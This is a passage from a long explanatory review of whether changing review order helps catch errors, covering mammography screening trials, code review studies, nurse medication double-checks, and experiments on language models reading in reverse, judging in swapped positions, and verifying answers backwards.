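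About 13% of the women in the trial's opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as assigned, often because a reader had overridden the order. The analysis kept these women in their assigned group, which would slightly dilute any benefit. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in Screening (CO-OPS) Trial* (2013), lists cancers that appear between screenings as an outcome to measure at three and a half years. Those results were not ready for the 2016 paper, though Taylor-Phillips and colleagues thought they were unlikely to show a pattern.

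Another weakness is that only 16 of the 46 centers hid the first reader's decision from the second. At the other centers, the second reader could look it up in the patient's record. A second reader who relied on that decision would gain little from being fresh at a different point in the batch. In another unplanned analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked only at the 366,824 women screened at the 16 centers. The detection rates were again 0.88% and 0.87%, and the recall rate was 4.23% in both groups. This suggests that access to the first reader's decision did not mask a benefit of reversal. It does not show whether hiding the decision improves detection, because centers were not randomly assigned to hide it.

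CO-OPS tested the order of items in a batch. Readers going backwards through a batch still examined each woman's four images however they liked, so the trial did not test the order of review within an item, such as reading the sentences of an essay from last to first. It also involved two readers and did not test one person rechecking their own work.

### File position in code review

Programmers usually have a colleague review their changes before adding them to a shared program. The website GitHub shows the reviewer the changed files in alphabetical order, and many reviewers follow that order at least in part. In an earlier study that Bacchelli (2022) summarizes, reviewers began with the first file shown in over half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list. According to *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025)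 found that 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to start with the largest changes.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, studied 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files near the end of a pull request's file list received fewer comments, even after allowing for the numbers of changed lines and commenters and whether a file contained tests. The correlation between position and comments was −0.20. But a reviewer might comment less on later files because the same point came up earlier, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment.

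Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change spread over five short files. They did not mention that the first and last files each contained a bug. One bug was a missed boundary case: customers at membership level 2 should have received a discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. The other was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program apply a second shipping charge to orders from the United Kingdom. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions, in which the faulty files swapped positions, and renamed the files so that the list stayed alphabetical.

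| Reviewers who found the bug | In the first file | In the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missed boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference was statistically significant for the boundary case but not for the missing "break". Fregnan and colleagues report 64% lower odds of finding the boundary bug when it was in the last file, which corresponds to a fall of about 41% in the share of reviewers who found it. The two results do not establish that position matters for one type of bug and not the other, because both differences are in the same direction and, with about 50 people in each group, the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

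Reduced effort is a likely explanation, since participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. In the typo experiments, finding an obvious error made people more likely to miss a subtle one, but here people who had found one bug were about as likely as the others to find the second. About three-quarters of participants later told Fregnan and colleagues that a bug's position had not influenced whether they found it.

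These figures allow a rough estimate of what a second reviewer working in reverse could add. Suppose the boundary-case bug is equally likely to be in the first or last file, and that each reviewer's chance of finding it is independent of the other's. If both start at the top, at least one of them finds the bug 85% of the time when it is in the first file and 59% when it is in the last, or 72% overall. If one starts at the bottom instead, at least one finds it 75% of the time in either place. Reversal adds only about three percentage points overall, but it raises detection in the last file from 59% to 75%. A team that knows its riskiest file is at the end would gain far more by asking everyone to start there.

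Rahman and colleagues looked for this effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, the share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth, but the correlation with position was only 0.02.

This is weak evidence that reviewers miss more bugs in later files. The measure labels more than half of all files as faulty, and a bug fixed later may not have been there during the review. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the effect of position is hard to separate from the effect of size. Rahman and colleagues present the result as an association. They found a clearer pattern in the comments. The odds that any given file would receive a comment fell by about 9% with each additional file in the pull request.

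### Starting with the tests or grouping related code

Review order can also change what reviewers know when they reach each part. In programming, tests are short programs that check whether the main code behaves as intended. Some reviewers like to read them first because they show what the code is supposed to do. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 92 developers to review changes with the tests first, with the main code first, or with no tests shown. Those shown both could switch between them at any time. The table gives the average share of planted problems that reviewers found. Maintainability issues are faults, such as misleading names, that make code harder to work with but don't make it fail.

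| | Tests first | Main code first | No tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the main code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues in the main code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability issues in the tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Developers who started with the tests found more than twice as many bugs in the tests, but fewer than half as many maintainability issues in the main code. The other differences between the first two columns, including time, were not statistically significant. Reading the tests first seems to have shifted the reviewers' effort without making them better at reviewing overall.

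Reviewers who never saw the tests found the same share of bugs in the main code as reviewers who read the tests first, and they took less time. This also gives little support to the idea that tests help reviewers understand the main code well enough to find its bugs. However, the tests in this experiment contained planted bugs, so good tests might help more. Spadini and colleagues also surveyed developers, one of whom gave this reason for starting with the main code: "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get".

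Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested a different reason for changing the order, which is that reviewers should have less to remember when related pieces of code are next to each other. Some bugs become apparent only when a reviewer compares two pieces of code. For example, one part of a program may pass two values to another in the wrong order, though each part looks fine by itself.

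Fifty developers completed one small review and two large ones. Each developer did one large review in an order that Baum and colleagues' theory predicted would be better and the other in an order it predicted would be worse. Developers found a median of 10.1 bugs per hour with the order predicted to be better and 7.0 with the other, but the means were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1. The difference was not statistically significant.

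The most realistic comparison kept all changes to a file together and varied only how well the order grouped related pieces. Its 18 developers found a median of 8.7 bugs per hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse one, but this difference was not significant either. In another comparison, where the order could separate changes to the same file, the median favored better grouping while the mean slightly favored worse grouping.

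Baum and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 60 people, so the study could have missed a useful effect. Of the 37 people who dropped out during the large reviews, 23 were working with one of the worse orders. If the people who found those orders hardest left, the remaining results would understate the benefit of good grouping.

The same experiment gives clearer evidence that effort falls from one review to the next. On average, developers spent 30.0 minutes on the first large review and found 3.7 bugs, then spent 20.7 minutes on the second and found 3.0. Baum and colleagues varied which code came first, so these declines probably reflect the developers' effort more than the difficulty of the code.

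These two experiments come closer than CO-OPS to testing order within an item, because reviewers saw the parts of a single code change in a different order. But neither reversed the code line by line. Grouping related pieces is in some ways the opposite of reading backwards word by word, since it aims to give the reader more context. Developers now also use language models to review code, and they can vary the order of the files there too.

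### Double-checks of medication

In many hospitals, a second nurse must check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The check is independent if the second nurse reads the original order before learning what the first nurse concluded, and primed if the first nurse shares information that may influence the second.

Suppose a doctor orders 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The right dose is 180 milligrams, but the first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and prepares 315. If that nurse asks a colleague to confirm that 21 times 15 is 315, the colleague will agree, because the multiplication is correct. A colleague who starts from the chart will get 180 and see that the doses don't match. But if the chart gives the wrong weight, both nurses will reach the same wrong dose, and they would have to weigh the child again to discover the error.

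In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and 15 others, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. According to the review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, the nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were primed, meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other's check, and these did not significantly reduce errors compared with a single check. Each double-check averaged 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, according to IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*.

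This is good evidence that a rule requiring two nurses does not guarantee two independent checks. It is much weaker evidence about how well independent checks work, because so few took place. If 1% of the 5,140 doses had received one, that would be only about 50. Nobody assigned the type of check at random either, so nurses may have taken more care over doses that were already more likely to go wrong.

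In the same study, however, errors were less likely and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, according to Patient Safety Learning. Perhaps nurses paid more attention when they had a reason to ask for help. But nurses who volunteer for an extra check may also be more careful in general, in which case the check itself might explain little of the difference.

Other research leaves the overall value of double-checking uncertain. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of missed doses where staff had double-checked, but it also describes a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors more than single-checking. Most studies in that review did not define an independent check or record whether staff had carried one out. A study that groups primed and independent checks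 together could find no benefit even if the independent checks worked well.

Nurses have practical reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing and interviewing staff on children's wards, found that they lacked the time and people for independent checks. Some also thought it was pointless to repeat the whole process for familiar medicines. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This is often true, which makes the habit hard to break, but a second nurse who checks the dose against memory would miss a change in the order or in the patient's condition.

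People may also leave out most of a double-check without being primed. In a training simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff had to find errors and avoid hazards, eight in all, while preparing an opioid for a patient. They typically dealt with six, but carried out only one of the seven steps in the double-check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did. A second person's signature is therefore poor evidence that anyone repeated the work. The simulation did not measure how many more errors a full double-check would have caught.

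### When to change the order and when to hide the answer

Changing the order should help most when attention or effort declines during the review. Code reviewers in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment spent less time on the last file, but there was no sign that screening readers found fewer cancers late in a batch. One possible reason for the difference is that a screening reader must record a decision about every woman, while a code reviewer can finish without commenting on the last file. The screening readers were also accredited specialists who each examined at least 5,000 cases a year and had their results audited, whereas the code reviewers were online volunteers.

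If the missing decisions are the problem, asking reviewers to sign off each file could reduce the effect of position without changing the order. Rahman and colleagues suggest that review software should show which files a reviewer has opened, commented on or marked as reviewed. A trial could compare such a system with reversing the list. It should measure how many planted bugs reviewers find, because a tired reviewer might still mark every file as reviewed without checking it properly.

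Shorter reviews might also help. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, 76% of developers found a bug involving two swapped values in the small review. Only 36% found a similar bug in a large review when it came first among the large ones. The small review always came first and used different code, so its length may not explain the whole difference. But the 40-point gap is much larger than the three points that reversing a second reviewer's order would add in the example based on Fregnan and colleagues' results.

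Reversing the order of review doesn't help if the reviewer has already heard the answer. A nurse who hears "315 milligrams" before checking a dose may accept it without doing the calculation, whether it is the first or the last dose of the shift. In an invented example, a second nurse working independently would catch 70% of the first nurse's errors. If hearing the answer leads the second nurse to skip the calculation four times out of five, the check catches only 14%. Nurses can avoid this by writing down the dose they calculate before comparing, as in double entry of data.

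Seeing a colleague's work can sometimes help. In code review, later reviewers can often read earlier reviewers' comments. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether a comment about one bug would make reviewers overlook bugs of other types. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, it did not, and it reminded reviewers to look for a kind of bug they would not usually consider. A reviewer who reads a comment about a bug learns that the code contains mistakes, whereas one who sees a colleague's finished dose may assume it is right. A second reviewer could keep the check independent and still get the reminder by forming an opinion before reading the earlier comments.

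## Experiments that change the order in which a language model reads

A person who reads on page 3 that a firm has three directors, and on page 9 that it has two, can go back and reread page 3 with the contradiction in mind. An ordinary language model processes page 3 once, before it reaches page 9, and nothing on the later pages can change the result.

### What comes before a token

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. It then updates the list many times, mixing in information from other tokens, a process called attention. In most models attention is causal, reaching back but never forward. If the text is *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, the numbers that the model computes for token *i* are

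*h*ᵢ = *f*(*t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ)

Moving a passage changes what comes before it, so *h*ᵢ changes for the tokens in it even though the words stay the same.

If a prompt gives the solution to the pencil problem before the question, the model processes "150 × 0.50 = £75" before the words "less 10%". Its internal numbers for that line therefore can't reflect the discount, as they could if the question came first. In both cases the model writes its verdict last and can draw on the whole prompt. It can still catch the missing discount when the question comes second, but it has to work from a version of the line that it computed without the question.

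A simple remedy is to give the model the same text twice, so that the tokens in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repeating the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 tests of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models and worsened them in none. The benefit was small or absent when the models wrote out their reasoning first, perhaps because reasoning models often restate parts of the request anyway. A full second copy also quadruples the computation needed for attention, according to *PARTREP* (2026), which proposes repeating only the most important tokens.

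More copies may help further when the task is to label individual words. Earlier studies found that one repetition was enough for tasks about a text as a whole, but in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026), performance on word-level tasks rose with each repetition. Looking for wrong words is a word-level task, so rereading forwards can help a model for reasons unrelated to wandering attention. A reverse-order pass therefore has to do better than a forward reread to show that the change in order helps.

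### Code listed in reverse

In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how order affects fault localization, the task of finding which part of a program causes a failure. They gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 a failing test, its error message and a list of the methods (named blocks of code) that the test had run, and asked them to rank the ten most suspicious methods. The faults came from real software, 501 from Java projects and 207 from Python projects.

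One version of each list put the faulty method first, followed by the other methods in the order the program called them. A second version reversed this order, so the faulty method came last. The table gives GPT-4o mini's results for Java.

| Order of the list | Faulty method ranked first | Faulty method in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty method first | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Partly shuffled | 26.1% | 38.6% |
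| Random | about 21% | about 33% |
| Faulty method last | 19.4% | 26.3% |

In Python, the share ranked first fell from about a third to 2.6%. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar decline on both sets.

A program that copied out the list without examining any code would score 100% in the first row and 0% in the last, so these results don't show that forward order finds more faults. The models probably did some of this copying. In the Java results, putting the faulty method first raised the score by 36 points compared with random order, while putting it last lowered the score by only about two. Someone looking for a real fault doesn't know where it is, so they can't choose the favorable order.

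Reversal lowered the score even on short lists, from 79% to 44% in the shortest quarter of the Java prompts, which had about six methods each. Rafi and colleagues also renamed the methods, in case the models had memorized the faults in training, and the gap remained.

Splitting the list worked much better than reordering it. When the model received ten methods at a time, along with its ranking so far, it ranked the faulty method first in 43.3% of Java cases with the favorable order and 42.1% with the reversed order. Both figures are about double its score on whole lists in random order. Splitting the list takes more calls to the model, so the comparison doesn't hold effort equal, but the result resembles the finding that human reviewers catch more bugs in short reviews.

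An order can also carry useful information. When Rafi and colleagues sorted the methods by the ranking of DepGraph, an existing fault-finding tool, the model's top choice was right 48% of the time. The order gave the model DepGraph's estimate of where the fault was. Both language models are old by 2026 standards, so the size of these effects may have changed.

### Answers judged in either position

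Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. They can test for position bias by showing the model the same pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with a small Qwen3 model and 76% with a small Llama 3 model.

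The problem persists in larger models. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) required four judges to each pick a winner in 1,200 pairs. Swapping the order within a pair reversed GPT-OSS-120b's verdict in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1's in 53%.

These rates put a ceiling on how accurate a judge can be. Suppose one summary in each pair really is better, and let *f* be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same position both times. On those pairs it is right exactly once in two attempts. If *c* is its accuracy on the other pairs, then

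average accuracy = (1 − *f*)*c* + *f*/2 ≤ 1 − *f*/2

A judge with *f* = 0.53 can't average more than 73.5%, and one with *f* = 0.24 can't average more than 88%. Some reversals are harmless, because the two summaries may be about equally good and the judge couldn't call a tie.

Swapping the answers identifies the pairs on which the judge is unreliable, but it doesn't raise that average. A developer can then discard the verdicts on those pairs or send the pairs to a person. The remaining verdicts may be more accurate, but with DeepSeek-V3.1 fewer than half would remain.

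No single order suits every judge either. Earlier judges most often favored the first answer, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second. Position affected its verdict in 908 cases. In 794 of these, it picked whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it pick whichever came first in both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker preference. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when judges score answers against a list of criteria, the order of the criteria and of the available scores also affects the result.

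### Premises in a new order

Early studies, including the best known, *Premise Order Matters*, found that language models reasoned much better when premises appeared in the order a proof would use them, even though their order does not affect what follows from them. According to Rafi and colleagues' summary, shuffling the premises could reduce performance by more than 30%.

Shuffling the premises of simple problems hardly affects the accuracy of some newer models. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used puzzles about which things are in front of or behind others. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording the premises as well, for example by turning "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2.

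On other problems, the order of the information still affects accuracy. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the clues reduced the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 42.5% to 35.8% on puzzles about family relationships and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating plans. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asked four models whether a set of logical conditions could all be true at once. The order of the conditions had a significant effect on every type of problem. On one type, shuffling improved the results, possibly because it broke up groups of neighboring conditions that suggested a misleading pattern.

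A new order helped in other cases too. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave models problems designed to tempt people into particular fallacies. Reversing the order of the premises made most of the models significantly less likely to commit those fallacies, as it often does for people.

An example in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) suggests how the order of statements can affect a model's answer. GPT-4o worked through the statements in a puzzle from top to bottom and got the wrong answer. When the statements were reversed, it again worked from top to bottom but got the right answer, presumably because the new order matched the order in which the puzzle had to be solved. Across all the harder puzzles, shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points and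 lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16.

Order seems to matter least when the model only has to pick out an answer already worked out in the text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of models' chains of thought and asked for the final answer, and accuracy barely fell. But a reader can find the answer in a shuffled solution without knowing which line led to which, and often needs to know that to find a faulty step.

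### A changed verdict and a newly found error

Most of these experiments measure instability, meaning that a model gives the same content a different verdict when the order changes. If a model's verdicts change at random, they will vary in any order, and rereading in reverse will only produce another verdict that may differ by chance.

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. In one test in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adding irrelevant statements changed GPT-5 mini's answers from right to wrong on 14.8% of the problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its accuracy barely changed. The test added text and did not reorder it, but reordering could have the same effect.

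Reversing the reading order improves a review only if it finds real errors that a second forward pass would miss, without adding too many false alarms. A second forward pass can also find errors that the first missed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

The premise experiments come closer to showing a gain, because their problems have known right answers and some models did better after the order changed. But they compare only one reading in each order. They also test how well a model solves problems, which could improve without the model getting better at finding mistakes in someone else's solution.

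### Models trained from right to left

Researchers can train a model on reversed text, rather than reverse the text in a prompt, so that it learns to predict each token from those that come after it in the normal order. *BayesPrompt* (2026) points out that this produces a separate model with its own internal workings, not the forward model run backwards. Any benefit from adding a reversed model could therefore come from its direction or just from having a second model.

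The Reversal Curse, which researchers described in 2023, is one reason to expect the directions to differ. A model that learns from its training text that "Ada's teacher was Ben" may be unable to say whom Ben taught. The model is failing to recall a fact from training, which is different from failing to read a text in the prompt. A fair test also needs a reversed question that the original fact can answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, the fact that every whale is a mammal doesn't mean that every mammal is a whale.

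Newer work traces the failure to the order of the training text. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on facts in both orders answered forward and reverse questions about equally well. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that even when training succeeded, models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as a single fact. These were controlled training experiments, so they don't show how often the largest models of 2026 still fail in this way.

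Translation researchers used right-to-left models well before today's chatbots. A forward system generated several translations of a sentence, a second system scored each one from the last word to the first, and the researchers ranked the translations by their combined scores. According to *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), earlier work found that right-to-left training performed about as well as left-to-right training, both in translation and in general language modeling.

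In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained larger right-to-left models, and forward models of the same design, on the same data. The reverse models learned more slowly and did worse on most tests. At the larger size, the reverse model answered 39% of a set of trivia questions correctly and the forward model 57%. On school mathematics problems, the reverse model scored 1.7% and the forward model 16.8%.

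Yin and colleagues then used the reverse model to choose among 64 solutions from other models. Write *x* for the problem and *y* for a solution. The score was

P(*y* | *x*)^(1−λ) × P(*x* | *y*)^λ

The forward model computes the first term, the probability of the solution given the problem. The reverse model computes the second term, which is weighted by λ and is high when the problem is easy to reconstruct from the solution. If a solution ignores one of the problem's conditions, that condition should be hard to reconstruct. This is a form of noisy-channel reasoning, which may also explain why people overlook a doubled "the".

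With QwenMath, a forward model for mathematics, this method chose a correct solution for 80.8% of the problems on the MATH-500 test. Picking one of the 64 solutions at random gave 73.9%, and having the model take its most probable next token at each step gave 78.0%. On a competition with 30 problems, this method got seven correct answers, compared with five from taking the most probable token.

The experiment doesn't show that the reverse direction was responsible, because it included no comparison with a second forward model or with choosing the solution to which the first one gave the highest probability. Yin and colleagues write that the two directions make systematically different errors, but their evidence is mostly that the models do well on different tests and produce different kinds of reasoning. The scores on school mathematics leave little room for such a difference. One model solved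 1.7% of the problems and the other 16.8%, so both must have failed on at least 81%.

An older experiment on grammar gives better evidence. Ge, Wei and Zhou (2018), in *Reaching Human-level Performance in Automatic Grammatical Error Correction*, trained two correctors that each read the whole faulty sentence. One wrote the corrected version from left to right, the other from right to left. The right-to-left corrector should be better at restoring a missing "the" before "park", because it has already written "park". The left-to-right corrector should be better at changing "She come" to "She comes", because it has already written "She". The last column of the table is calculated from the two single scores.

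| Share of errors corrected | Left to right | Right to left | Right to left, then left to right | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and determiners | 22.3% | 25.7% | 30.4% | 42.3% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 36.8% | 30.9% | 39.5% | 56.3% |
| Singular or plural nouns | 38.0% | 32.1% | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Verb forms | 31.7% | 25.1% | 33.5% | 48.8% |

The two correctors had different strengths, as predicted, but mostly missed the same errors. The left-to-right corrector fixed 22% of article errors when it worked alone, but only about 6% of those that remained after the right-to-left corrector had finished. The comparison is slightly rough because the left-to-right corrector worked on the other's output and could undo some of its changes.

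The table does not include a test of running the left-to-right corrector twice. The same researchers tried this in separate experiments with an earlier corrector. The second forward run changed only 23 more of the 1,312 test sentences and raised the share of errors corrected from 30.1% to 30.5%. In their later system, using both directions raised the share from 36.3% to 40.2%. This makes it more likely that the change of direction, or at least the change of model, helped in a way that repetition would not.

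But the share of edits that were right fell from 74.1% to 68.5%. For every 100 errors in the text, that means about four more errors corrected and six more wrong edits.

### The same steps reviewed in both directions

Two searches of arXiv found no study in which a language model proofreads the same faulty text forwards, backwards and in random order. The closest experiment is in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), in which Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained a small verifier to score each step of a mathematical solution twice. The verifier reads the question first both times, then reads the steps from first to last on one pass and from last to first on the other. The words within each step stay in their normal order, which keeps the grammar and arithmetic of each line intact.

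The verifier had to choose the best of up to 128 solutions to each problem. Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared it with pairs of verifiers that both read in the same direction, to control for the extra computation. The table averages their results over two sets of problems, three sources of solutions and two ways of training the verifier.

| Passes | Chosen solution had the right answer |
|---|---|
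| One forward | 46.9% |
| One reverse | 46.3% |
| Two forward | 47.7% |
| Two reverse | 47.7% |
| One of each, averaged equally | 49.8% |
| One of each, with learned weights | 50.9% |

A reverse pass alone was no better than a forward one, but combining one of each worked better than combining two in the same direction, as expected if the two directions miss different errors. The fairest comparison uses the equally weighted average of a forward and a reverse pass, because the forward pairs had no learned weights. That average beat two forward passes by about two percentage points overall and in 11 of the 12 individual comparisons.

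Causal attention may explain this. On a forward pass, the verifier scores the first step before seeing how later steps use it, and the last step after seeing all the others. On a reverse pass, it sees the later steps first. Consistent with this, the forward verifier's scores were more accurate near the end of a solution and the reverse verifier's near the beginning. The system also learned to give more weight to the reverse pass for early steps and to the forward pass for late ones.

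In one example, the problem defines a sequence that starts at 1, with each term equal to twice the previous one plus 1 (1, 3, 7, 15). The solution uses a guessed formula, 2*n* − 1, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7, and follows it with a faulty proof. The forward verifier gave every step a score of at least 0.99 out of 1. The reverse verifier read the final formula straight after the question, before any of the argument for it, and scored that step 0.08, so in this case it worked much like a check that starts from the answer.

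Zhang, Gao and colleagues also tested whether the verifier could locate the first faulty step in a solution, which is a more direct test of finding errors than choosing a solution with the right answer. On 3,400 solutions that experts had marked, adding the reverse pass raised the average score from 24.6 to 30.2 out of 100. The score combines finding the faulty step with recognizing flawless solutions. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second pass, because the test compared two passes with one. The same limitation applies to *AgentV-RL*, where the forward and backward agents worked best together but used twice as many tokens as either agent alone.

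The result on choosing solutions is the best evidence here that reversing the order can help a model. However, it covers only mathematics and comes from a verifier with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far smaller than the leading systems. The verifier also learned from solutions in both orders, which may have helped it in a way that telling a chatbot to read backwards would not.

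The reverse pass may help because it lets the verifier see the later steps before it scores the early ones. If so, giving the verifier the whole solution twice in the normal order and scoring the second copy might work as well, since the verifier would already have seen every step. A trial could compare this method with a forward pass plus a reverse pass, and with a forward pass plus a pass in random order. If the random order did as well as the reverse order, the benefit would come from varying the context rather than from working backwards.

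## Experiments that check a model's answer from the end backwards

The verifier that scored solutions in both directions had the same task each time, and only the order of the steps changed. Most work on "backward" checks for language models changes the task instead. The model verifies the final answer by reasoning backward from it, which it can do while reading and writing in the normal direction.

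### Recovering a hidden condition

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model answer each problem several times. They then hid one number in the problem and had the model try to work it out by assuming that one of its answers was right. They repeated this for each number and each different answer, and chose the answer that let the model recover the hidden numbers most often.

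On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the backward check raised one early GPT model's accuracy from 60.81% to 65.14%. But the first figure comes from a single answer to each problem, and the second from using the backward check to choose among several. Taking the most common of several answers, without the backward check, gave 78.00%, and adding the check to that vote gave 78.32%.

*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) combined voting with a simpler version of the check. In one example, the model has to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The right answer is 21, but the model gave it in only 16 of 40 attempts and answered 23 in the other 24. The researchers then hid the 69 and had the model work it out from each answer. The model recovered 69 in all ten attempts when it assumed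 the answer was 21, but got 75 every time when it assumed 23.

Each answer's combined score is proportional to

√(share of forward votes × share of backward votes)

The answer 21 has a forward share of 0.4 and a backward share of almost 1, while 23 has a forward share of 0.6 and a backward share of almost 0. The two shares are multiplied, so 21 gets the higher score. An answer that never lets the model recover a hidden number will lose to one that does, however many forward votes it has.

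The table gives average accuracy over six sets of problems. The backward-only method still chooses among answers that the model produced by working forwards.

| | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 76.6% | 82.7% | 90.6% |
| Forward votes only | 81.4% | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| Backward votes only | 82.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Both | 83.5% | 86.6% | 91.4% |

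The combination used more computation than forward voting alone. But Jiang and colleagues found that forward voting soon stopped improving as they added attempts, so more forward votes would probably not have produced the same gain. For GPT-4, the gain over forward voting was only 0.3 points.

With a different prompt, forward voting by GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on 505 problems, and adding the backward check reduced the failures to 451. On 211 of the 505, no attempt had reached the right answer, so choosing between the answers could not help.

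Wrong answers can also pass this kind of test. They led to the hidden number about half as often as right answers did. One likely reason is that a model can repeat its mistake in reverse, as with the forgotten discount in the pencil problem.

Some hidden numbers are also poor tests of the answer. *ReverseMath* (2026), which hides numbers to create new problems, uses a model to screen out problems that have more than one possible solution or that reveal the hidden number. If the pencil problem also stated that the shop started with 180 pencils, a model could recover the 12 boxes from 180 ÷ 15 without using the answer. Other numbers can't be recovered even from the right answer. Weng and colleagues give the example of the hours someone worked on Friday in a question that asks only about weekend pay.

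### Rebuilding the problem from the solution

A full solution contains more clues to the original problem than the final answer alone. In *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a model read its own solution, wrote out the problem it seemed to solve, and compared that problem with the original, condition by condition. From the faulty pencil solution, the model might reconstruct a problem in which the shop sells its pencils for £0.50 each, and the comparison would reveal the missing discount. But the reconstructed problem would still have 12 boxes of 15 pencils, so the comparison would not reveal the mistake of calculating 12 × 15 as 170.

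Among 100 problems that ChatGPT had answered wrongly, the method found the cause in 26 of the 45 cases where the model had overlooked a condition, invented one or misread the question. It found none of the other 55 errors, which included mistakes in calculation and logic.

Xue and colleagues also compared the reconstruction check with extra attempts, using nearly equal amounts of computation. Voting among 30 ordinary answers used about 5,600 tokens per problem and averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven sets of problems. Voting among three answers that had each gone through the check used about 5,450 tokens and averaged 84.5%. The checked answers did better on six of the seven sets, so the check seems to have been a slightly better use of computation than more attempts.

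In *ProgCo* (2025), the model writes a small program that takes the answer as input and tests whether the problem's other conditions hold. This makes the test explicit, but the model still decides which conditions to include, and a program that omits one, such as a discount, can accept the same wrong answer every time it runs.

Checking an answer against a problem's conditions is still relevant to stronger models. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined errors on 171 problems that are easier to solve backwards. Larger commercial models made no obvious calculation mistakes, but they still ignored constraints, relied on unproved assumptions and missed possible cases. Checking the answer can catch an ignored constraint, but it is less useful for a missed case, such as leaving out −2 when solving *x*² = 4. Liu and colleagues' remedy was to train models to solve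 problems backwards, which is different from checking a finished answer.

### Two checks on the same solution

BiVerify, Zou and colleagues' system, combines a backward check of the answer with a forward check of each claim in the reasoning. The model plans each check itself and can use algebra and constraint-solving software for both. The forward check also tests for completeness, so it should reject an answer that gives one solution when the question asks for all of them.

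The system accepts a solution only if the same version passes both checks. After any revision it discards earlier passes, because a change that satisfies one check may break something that passed the other. If a check fails because the model planned it badly, the system can keep the solution and revise the check. Each solution gets at most four checks, and the first is always backward.

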